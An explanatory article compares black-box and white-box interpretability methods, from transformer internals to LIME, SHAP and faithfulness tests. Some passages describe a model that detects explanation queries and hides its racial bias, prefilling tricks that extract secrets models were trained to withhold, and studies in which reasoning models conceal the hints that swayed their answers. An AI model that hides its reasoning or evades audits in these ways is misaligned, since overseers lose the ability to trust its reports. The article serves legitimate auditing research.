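# Black-box and white-box interpretability: what access to a system's internal representations adds

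## What can be observed outside and inside a neural network

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program that chains together many simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's performance on a set of examples, so the finished network can do its job without anyone having written down how.

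Black-box methods study a neural network using only its inputs and outputs, while white-box methods read, and usually change, the numbers inside it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the network as a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Behavioural study examines pairs of an input $x$ and an output $f_\theta(x)$, for some finite set of inputs. Mechanistic study, the best-known kind of white-box work, also examines $\theta$ and the values that the network computes along the way. White-box access includes all the evidence available from black-box access. How much it adds to an explanation is less obvious, and depends largely on whether the investigator interprets the internal numbers in the way the network uses them.

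### One prompt, followed through

A language model is a network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Most language models share a design called the transformer. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights, which OpenAI released. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 24 layers, 20.9 billion weights and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Suppose somebody gives it the text "The capital of France is", without the markers that normally set off a chat message.

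A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. If every word counts as one token, the prompt becomes five numbers. OpenAI has published the tokeniser, so an outsider can follow this step as well as an insider.

For each token, the model then looks up a vector of 2,880 numbers in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The outsider sees nothing from this step until the end of the computation. The five vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

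Each layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between positions: for every position it works out how much to take from that position and each earlier one, and adds the mixture to the vector there. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 64 units, called heads, that do this side by side. The layer's other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. In this model the MLP consists of 32 separate small networks, called experts, and a router selects four of them for each token. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream on entering layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

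$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each part only adds to the stream, so the final state $h_{24}$ is the sum of the starting vectors and 48 contributions, two from each layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Someone with access to the network's internals can read the whole stream. It has five vectors of 2,880 numbers at the start and after each of the 24 layers, for a total of 360,000 numbers. The attention patterns, the router's choices and the values inside each expert add more. Researchers call all of these numbers activations.

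Only the vector above the last token, "is", decides what comes next. The model multiplies that vector by a second large table and gets 201,088 scores, the logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If "Paris" scores three points higher than "a", it is about 20 ($e^3$) times as likely. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. The outsider sees only "Paris", not whether it was much more likely than the alternatives or only slightly more likely. A single token drawn from a vocabulary of this size carries at most 17.6 bits of information.

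Knowing a model's architecture narrows down what must have happened inside it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could predict the next token only from the present one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". In the example, the present token is "is", which has no special connection with France. The information that made "Paris" the top prediction must therefore have moved from the position of "France" to the position of "is", and only attention moves information between positions. An outsider who knows the architecture can infer this much, but needs access to the activations to find which attention heads moved the information.

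The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the activations change. Someone with access to both can compute gradients. The gradient of a quantity, such as the logit for "Paris", shows how much that quantity would rise or fall with a tiny change in any one weight or activation. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. An investigator can use the same calculation, one backward pass through the network, to find which weights or activations a given output is most sensitive to.

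### Levels of access

Black-box access lets someone choose a system's inputs and see its outputs, but nothing more. Grey-box access adds partial internal information, usually the scores or probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access lets them read, and usually change, the weights, activations and gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) took these terms from security and software testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divided these levels of access into finer steps. The table below uses a similar division, ordered from least access to most.

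| Access | Usual name | What an investigator can do that was impossible one row up |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Black-box | Try any input and record what the system does; prove that a failure exists by triggering it |
| Scores of the top few tokens | Grey-box | See near misses; get from one query a probability that would otherwise take many samples |
| All logits | Grey-box | Score any continuation, including ones the model would almost never produce |
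| Activations, to read | Grey-box if partial, white-box if full | Find out where in the network a piece of information is recoverable; tell apart two runs that end in the same output |
| Activations, to change | White-box | Alter a state in the middle of a run and observe whether the output changes |
| Weights and gradients | White-box | Work out which later parts read a given state; search for damaging inputs by following the gradient |
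| Fine-tuning (further training) | Usually white-box | Check whether a little training brings out an ability that the model did not show |

Text alone is more useful than its place in the table suggests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, because a system's answers to queries show how it would behave in practice, whatever happens inside it. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers sometimes swap in compressed or weaker models under heavy load without telling evaluators, in which case the answers show the behavior of a different system from the one being audited.

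Seeing scores as well as text mostly saves effort, because an outsider who sees only text can estimate a probability by repeating the same query. If the true probability is 0.9, a hundred queries give a standard error of three percentage points. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand, however, needs about 30,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of appearing even once. Commercial interfaces tend to give only part of the list of scores. *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a page of documentation for OpenAI's Java library, describes a log probability available for the 20 most likely tokens.

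With all the logits the investigator can score a text that the model did not write. For a text of $N$ tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and the perplexity is $e^L$, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is hesitating at each step. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) asks for logits on the ground that these are two standard measures of performance. A top-20 list leaves a gap in the sum wherever the actual next token falls outside the list.

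Outputs also reveal some facts about a model's internals. The logits are always the final vector multiplied by one fixed table, so however many sets of logits an outsider collects, they vary in no more independent directions than the residual stream has numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used an ordinary commercial interface to recover this table for two OpenAI models, up to symmetries, for under 20 dollars. They learned that the models' residual streams were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide, but not what any of those numbers represented.

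Reading activations shows that a model's internal state differs between two prompts, but researchers have to change the activations to learn whether the difference affects the output. A common experiment records the activations of certain components on one prompt and inserts them while the model processes another. If inserting activations from "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is" changes the answer to "Rome", then those activations carried the country in a form that the rest of the model uses. The weights show how components are connected, which activations don't show directly. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream by the matrix through which a later component reads from it. The product measures how much the later component picks up of what the earlier one wrote.

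Fine-tuning, the last entry in the table, is hard to classify. Anyone who has the weights can do it, but some companies also sell it through an interface that doesn't reveal activations. Charnock and colleagues therefore class fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, and fine-tuning with one's own loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, as white-box. Casper and colleagues count both as white-box. They also describe "de facto white-box access", in which an investigator can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. An investigator can therefore study a model's internals without having a copy of them, which matters in the dispute over what companies should let auditors see.

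### Information about how the system was made

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, source code, documentation, training settings and the results of internal tests. An investigator can have or lack this access at any of the levels in the table. For example, they may have the full training set but only be able to send the model text queries, or have all the weights without knowing what the training set contained.

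Other works define these categories differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data and training pipeline in white-box access. Its grey-box investigator is a business that uses somebody else's model and has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, none of which are internal signals of the network. Brundage and colleagues classify custom fine-tuning as black-box access. They classify the model's written chain of reasoning as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box. Readers therefore need to know which definition is being used to tell what an evaluator with "grey-box access" could observe.

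A network's training data is evidence for different things than its outputs and internal states are. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found previously overlooked hateful and abusive content in widely used training datasets. Such a finding can explain where a bad behaviour came from and suggest what to test for. Only a particular network's outputs or internal states can show whether it learned anything from that content and what it does with what it learned.

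### Four questions about a network

People who ask for an explanation of "Paris" may want different things, one of which is to know which inputs mattered. If replacing "France" with "Italy" changes the answer to "Rome", the name of the country mattered. This test needs only black-box access, but gradients, which require white-box access, can estimate the influence of every input token in one pass.

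Researchers may instead want to know what information an internal state holds, such as whether one could infer the continent from the vector at the token "is" after layer 12. Answering this requires access to activations. Or they may want to know how the model produced its answer, including which attention heads moved information from "France" and what the later layers did with it. Finally, they may care mainly about what the system will do on new inputs, such as the same question in Yoruba or a question about a country that recently moved its capital.

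Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. We can know that "France" mattered without knowing how the model represents it, or show that an outsider can recover the continent without knowing whether the model ever uses it. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) base their classification on the divide between information and procedure. They call the study of what a network represents "semantic interpretation" and the study of the operations it carries out on those representations "algorithmic interpretation".

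Proponents of black-box and white-box methods disagree most often about how to predict a model's behaviour, which is mostly what users and regulators need. Behavioural tests address this directly, but only for inputs like the ones tested. Barez and colleagues note that two models with the same outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one by a method that generalises and the other by a brittle shortcut, and that the difference may become apparent only after release. Knowing a model's procedure helps less than one might hope, because the model may use a different procedure on the next prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason, and that when researchers switch off one part of a model, the remaining components sometimes take over its function.

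Casper and colleagues give an example of how knowing what information a model's internal states contain might help predict its behavior. Suppose an auditor worries that a model will flatter users according to their politics. Test conversations can reveal instances of flattery, but finding none proves little. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal states whether the user had sounded conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model will not adapt its answers in this way. This reasoning is sound, but an auditor can try only some of the possible classifiers and so cannot be sure that none would succeed.

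### Access and comprehension

"White-box" describes what an investigator can access in a model, not what anyone understands about it. Access and understanding are easy to confuse because "black box" can refer to a lack of either. Davies and Khakzar use it for any model whose workings people cannot interpret by inspecting it, and they specify that they do not just mean models behind a company's interface. In their sense, gpt-oss-20b is a black box even though everybody has white-box access to it.

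Some researchers defend the stronger claim that neural networks are white boxes. They argue that a network is a computer program whose owner can read and rewrite every number in it with almost no effort, while a neuroscientist has to open a skull to record from a few cells. They emphasize gradients, which let a training procedure reshape the whole network without anyone understanding it. Critics reply that a trained network is more like an enormous compiled program with no labels or documentation, which most programmers would call closer to a black box even though they could inspect every bit. The critics also distinguish changing a system from understanding it. Someone could alter the behaviour of a sealed box by turning its hundred knobs and still not know how it works. Conversely, a simple thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, but anyone who knows that its metal strip bends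 with heat can understand it.

The critics have the stronger case about explanation. Easy reading and writing of a network's internal values makes experiments possible that no brain scientist could run, but it does not reveal what those values mean. Elhage and colleagues show this for the residual stream. If one rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, every number in the stream would be different but the model would behave exactly as before. So the 1,507th number in the vector above "is" has no meaning by itself, and only its relation to the matrices that use it can give it one. Davies and Khakzar reach a similar conclusion using David Marr's framework for neuroscience, which has three levels: the goal of a computation, its representations and algorithm, and its physical implementation. Without some interpretation, they argue, all one can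 say about a trained network at the middle level is that the vectors are its representations and the forward pass is its algorithm. Since this is true of every network, it does not explain how any particular one works.

Psychology had a comparable argument. In the 1950s and early 1960s its dominant school, behaviourism, held that stimulus and response could explain human behaviour without mental states. Davies and Khakzar recount how behaviourism failed to account for language acquisition, problem-solving and working memory, and how the "cognitive revolution" of the 1960s replaced it with the study of mental representation and information processing. They see most deep learning research as still behaviourist, and white-box interpretability as the possible start of a similar shift. The parallel works well for the kinds of question asked but less well for access, because cognitive psychologists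 could not read anyone's internal states either. They inferred memory stores and mental images largely from errors and reaction times. An outsider can therefore hold detailed theories about a system's representations, but can test them only by observing more behaviour.

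## Explaining a system by querying it

An outsider who sees only a system's behaviour can still choose which inputs to give it. In the 2010s researchers used such queries to explain classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A method that needs only queries works on classifiers of any design, from collections of decision trees to neural networks, and on products whose makers refuse to cooperate.

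### LIME

A classifier may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply around a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which relies on this local simplicity.

Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and somebody wants to know why it labelled a certain post atheist. LIME lists the words in the post and makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted. It sends every copy to the classifier and records the probability of "atheism". It then fits a linear model, which predicts that probability by adding up one number for each word still present. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit, and a limit on the number of words keeps the result readable. If $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for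 an altered copy $z$, and $z'$ is the list of 1s and 0s that records which words it kept, then the explanation $g$ minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $D$ measures the distance from the original post $x$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

The newsgroup classifier was right about 94 per cent of posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on religious and atheist websites, its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the newsgroup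 posts, at 88.6 per cent, but higher on the websites, at 69.0 per cent.

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students suggested that the classifier might be using snow, and 10 trusted it. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. Snow is easy for LIME to show because it occupies a definite part of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of patches could explain a classifier that calls sepia photographs "retro", because the tint is everywhere. LIME's linear model also fits badly where the classifier's behaviour changes sharply even close to the input, though the user can measure the misfit on the altered copies.

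### SHAP

LIME's numbers depend on somewhat arbitrary choices, such as how quickly the weights should fall with distance. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced these choices with a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Their method, SHAP, treats the inputs as players and the output as the winnings. If $F$ is the set of inputs and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known, then input $i$ receives the Shapley value

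$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the amount that $i$ adds when it joins the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value of $i$ is therefore the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over all orderings.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on two inputs, a high income and a steady job. For simplicity, an absent input means that the applicant lacks that advantage. An applicant with neither scores 10, one with only the income scores 30, one with only the job scores 20, and one with both scores 80. The inputs interact, because they add 70 points together but only 20 and 10 separately.

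| Order of arrival | Income adds | Job adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then job | 20 | 50 |
| Job, then income | 60 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 30 |

The two values sum to 70, the difference between 80 and 10. SHAP splits the 40 points due to the interaction equally between the inputs.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The values plus the starting score must equal the model's output. An absent input must get a value of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's value must not fall. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires considering every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values, which gives a practical way to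 estimate them.

### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about how much each input contributed than about what would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling her exactly that: she earns £30,000, and with £45,000 she would have got the loan. To find such a statement, they search for an input $x'$ that produces the desired output $y'$ while staying close to the real input $x$:

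$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term penalises missing the target output and the second penalises distance. The search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target.

The choice of distance $d$ matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes to each student's inputs that would give an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a previous grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. A distance that accounted for how much each input normally varies gave usable answers, such as a higher exam score.

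The counterfactuals for the black students also changed their race to white. This is direct evidence that the network treated them differently because of race, and finding it didn't require interpreting the network's 941 weights. But as Wachter and colleagues note, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the network ignored race. None of the white students' counterfactuals changed race, although the network plainly used it. A counterfactual shows one way to change a decision, and the decision may also depend on other variables.

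The title of their paper describes what the applicant needs to know. Their search used a gradient-based optimiser, so by the usual definitions the company computing the explanation had white-box access. An outsider could look for counterfactuals by trial and error, but would need many more queries.

### Where attributions mislead

The lender's model also illustrates how an attribution can fail. Suppose a second model always adds 40 points for a high income and 30 for a steady job. An applicant with both again scores 80, and SHAP again assigns 40 and 30. If she loses her job, her score falls to 50 under the second model but to 30 under the original. If the lender approves anyone above 45, she keeps her loan under the second model and loses it under the original. She could not have predicted which would happen from the SHAP values, because they are the same for both models.

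Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP is one such method, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

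Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about what the model does near an input, for instance that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly when one or the other hypothesis is true, taken over the worst case among the models that fit it. For every test that looks only at the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

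which is no better than the user could do by tossing a coin.

A model with one input shows why. Completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. Changing the function far from $x$, while leaving it the same near $x$, can give that average any value, and therefore the attribution too. A function that rises around $x$ can thus receive the same attribution as one that falls there. The proof needs some baseline data outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions. Neural networks meet the second condition. The proof does not apply to linear models, which SHAP describes correctly.

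This is a worst-case result, and training might produce only well-behaved models in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training neural networks on five standard tables of data and three sets of images. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. Such errors can have serious consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

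Integrated Gradients uses white-box information and fails in the same way, so greater access does not remove the difficulty. The difficulty comes from compressing a model's behaviour into one number per input before deciding what to ask. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model until the answer is clear. They give the example of testing whether any of ten pixels in an X-ray's watermark affects a diagnosis. Provided that the output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a real effect over 90 per cent of the time and never report a false one. This is slow, but the user tests the behaviour directly instead of inferring it from a summary.

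*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility proof, for very simple functions with correlated inputs. As a partial remedy, it proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead of single ones.

Another weakness of LIME and SHAP is that they query the system on inputs unlike those it normally receives. Deleting random words produces text that nobody would write. SHAP implementations usually replace missing features with values from other examples as if the features were independent, which can produce a 19-year-old who has held the same job for thirty years. The system's outputs for such queries may have little to do with how it treats real cases.

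A dishonest developer can exploit the fact that LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes a biased model that includes a detector for such inputs, and tests it on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The model uses race to decide real cases but ignores race when it detects an explanation method. Both LIME and SHAP ranked race as the most important feature when the detector was poor, but neither did when it was accurate enough. Querying with pairs of realistic cases that differ only in race would be much harder to evade, because the detector would have no unrealistic inputs to detect.

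People still use these methods despite their limitations. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) used a language model to select and classify about 2,000 papers on interpreting language-processing systems. They found that researchers outside that field favoured SHAP and LIME, probably because the software is easy to use, and rarely tried to explain a model's internal components. For example, a physician who wants to know why a system flagged one patient has little use for a description of what its middle layers do.

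### Querying a language model

In systematic prompt variation, an investigator tests counterfactuals on a language model by changing only one element of a prompt and comparing the answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a moral dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it drives straight on and four women if it swerves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. These two queries were enough to show that the stated principle did not govern the choice and that the sex of the victims affected it.

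Variation in a language model's answers from one run to the next can also help identify invented details. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, samples several answers to the same question and compares them, on the assumption that facts the model has learned will recur and invented details will differ. This takes several times as many queries, and it misses errors that the model repeats every time.

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, try to detect such inventions, called hallucinations, from a single answer. They pass the answer through a separate embedding model, a network that turns each token into a vector. From labelled examples they fit two sets of equations for predicting each vector from the one before, using true answers for one set ($A_c$) and hallucinated answers for the other ($A_h$). For a new answer they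 compute

$$\Delta\mathcal{E}=\Big(\sum_k \epsilon_{h,k}^2\Big)^{1/2}-\Big(\sum_k \epsilon_{c,k}^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\epsilon_{h,k}$ and $\epsilon_{c,k}$ are the errors of the two predictions at token $k$. A low score means that the equations fitted to hallucinations predicted the answer better, and the detector flags it. The detector is black-box towards the system under test, although it reads the internal states of another network.

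On HaluEval, a collection of true and false summaries, the detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 80.1 to 99.3 per cent, depending on the embedding model. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on true and false answers, so chance is 50 per cent. On WikiBio, a set of biographies written by a language model, the detector's best score for finding false sentences was 85.3, against 82.0 for SelfCheckGPT and 73.0 for guessing. On FELM, which covers subjects such as mathematics and science, it reached a balanced accuracy of 68.4 per cent, slightly above GPT-4's 67.1 per cent.

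These scores are probably somewhat inflated. Wilson and Akrout report balanced accuracy at whichever threshold maximises it, but a user has to choose the threshold in advance. Their WikiBio test also used only 32 biographies. The embedding model that scored 99.3 per cent on HaluEval scored about 66 and 68 per cent on the other two sets. Such a large drop suggests that HaluEval's true and false summaries differ in style as well as accuracy, and that the detector partly relies on style.

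Other techniques aim to elicit information that a model has learned to withhold. In prefilling, for example, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Each token the model generates depends on all the text before it, including words it did not choose, and a refusal is an unlikely continuation of that opening.

An investigator can also have the model write the user's next message. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a secret and deny knowing it. In one of their prompts, the assistant refuses to reveal the secret but bets that the user can guess it. The investigator begins the user's reply with "Yes, it's:" and the model completes it. The idea is that the model learned to keep secrets when writing as the assistant, but may not keep them when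 writing as someone else.

Cywiński and colleagues class both techniques as black-box, because the investigator only supplies and reads tokens, and both did well in their tests. Both require control over the whole text that reaches the model, which ordinary chat products may not allow. Almost any language model will complete "My secret is:" with something, so a single completion is weak evidence unless different openings produce the same answer, or a comparable model that lacks the secret gives a different one.

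### Asking the model to explain itself

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Many now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that precedes the answer. Such an explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can test this without access to the model's internals by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

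In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran such a test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another claimed the model had chosen it before, and another presented it as taken from a database without permission. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer in the hint. Young then asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

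On average, models disclosed what had influenced their answers in 69.7 per cent of cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They disclosed using an unauthorised answer 79.4 per cent of the time, but disclosed following an answer presented as their own earlier choice only 35.5 per cent of the time. Larger models did not reliably disclose these influences more often.

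The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend heavily on how the transcripts are scored. A second scoring procedure, which counted certain key phrases as acknowledgement, gave an average of 82.6 per cent on the same transcripts. For the professor's opinion, it gave 97.3 per cent where the first procedure gave 53.9, presumably because a model can mention the professor without admitting that the opinion decided its answer. Young found 74.8 per cent for the model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39 per cent in the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues that Young adapted. Young's hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient, so the higher figure does not show that the model improved. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

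It also matters which text the outsider can see. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In 55.4 per cent of its 10,506 cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8 per cent it mentioned the hint in neither. Young suggests that models suppress the admission. His prompts could also explain the gap, since they told the models to select exactly one answer and gave them no reason to discuss how they had reached it. Either way, someone who sees only final answers will miss most of these influences, so an auditor has good reason to ask for the reasoning text.

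Planted hints are an artificial test, and it loses its value as models learn to ignore them. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured whether an explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do next. They gave a model a short description, of a heart patient for example, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. They then took a second patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two respects. Another model, the predictor, guessed how the first would answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

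$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the NSG is 30 per cent.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap. They helped most with diabetes predictions and least with moral dilemmas, where the average was 6 per cent. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues sampled Qwen3-32B repeatedly and estimated that perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have closed 77.8 per cent of the gap, while its explanations closed 35.6 per cent.

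Whether bigger models explain themselves better depends on the test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own answer would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues saw explanations improve with size among the small open models but found no clear trend among the commercial ones. Writing an edit that works takes skill as well as self-knowledge, which may be why size helps more in the first test.

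A model's explanation could be useful because it draws on information about the model's own workings, or merely because it reflects good general reasoning about the question. To separate these, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (such as Qwen 3 or Claude 4.5) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own reasons. The advantage looks real but small, since the outside explanations provided around nine-tenths of the benefit without any access to the first model's internal states.

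## Proofs about the limits of queries and of full access

A query shows what a system does with one input. Predicting what it will do with another requires an assumption about how the two inputs are related, and a simple count shows how much the prediction depends on that assumption.

Suppose a system takes ten yes/no inputs, which allow $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, and returns yes or no. A function may return either answer for each combination, so there are $2^{1{,}024}$ possible functions. Ten queries settle ten of the answers and leave $2^{1{,}014}$ functions that fit the results. For any combination not yet tried, exactly half of those functions return yes. This is still true after 1,023 queries, when the two remaining functions give different answers for the last combination. Language models have far more possible inputs. For example, gpt-oss-20b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens,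 so it accepts about $3\times10^{26}$ different five-token prompts.

Identifying a function takes far fewer queries if we can assume it is simple. If the answer depends on at most one of the ten inputs, only 22 functions are possible: ten that copy an input, ten that reverse one, and two that always return the same answer. Ten random queries will then leave a single candidate at least 98 per cent of the time. If the answer may depend on up to three inputs, there are 26,632 possible functions. Ten answers can form only 1,024 patterns, which is too few to distinguish all of these functions, so at least 15 queries are necessary.

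A theorem by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth makes the relationship general. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses it in its proofs. The theorem uses the VC dimension $d$ of a set of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which the set can produce every possible pattern of answers. For any such set, there is a method that sees $m-1$ random examples and then gets a new random case wrong with probability at most $d/m$. In the three-input case, $d$ is at most 14, because 15 inputs have 32,768 possible patterns and there are fewer functions than patterns. So 139 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of 10 per cent or less. Without any assumption, $d$ is 1,024, and the same guarantee would take over 10,000 examples, ten times as many as there are cases to test.

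In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained language models to follow hidden rules about ten named fields. Given ten examples, a program that assumed the rules were small decision trees correctly predicted 97.3 per cent of new decisions when the rule used one field, but 58.2 per cent when it used four. A program that copied the answer to the most similar example scored 72.8 and 59.0 per cent. Assuming the right kind of rule therefore helped a lot with the simplest rules but not with the most complicated ones, at least with so few examples.

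The theorem also requires the new cases to come from the same source as the examples. A system that misbehaves on one input in a million can easily pass the test, and auditors often worry most about such inputs.

### Identical behaviour from different internals

Even a complete record of a system's behaviour doesn't determine how it works. For example, a function might take ten yes-or-no inputs and return yes when the third and seventh are both yes. A program that checks those two inputs would give the same answer to every query as one that looks up the answer in a stored list of 1,024 entries.

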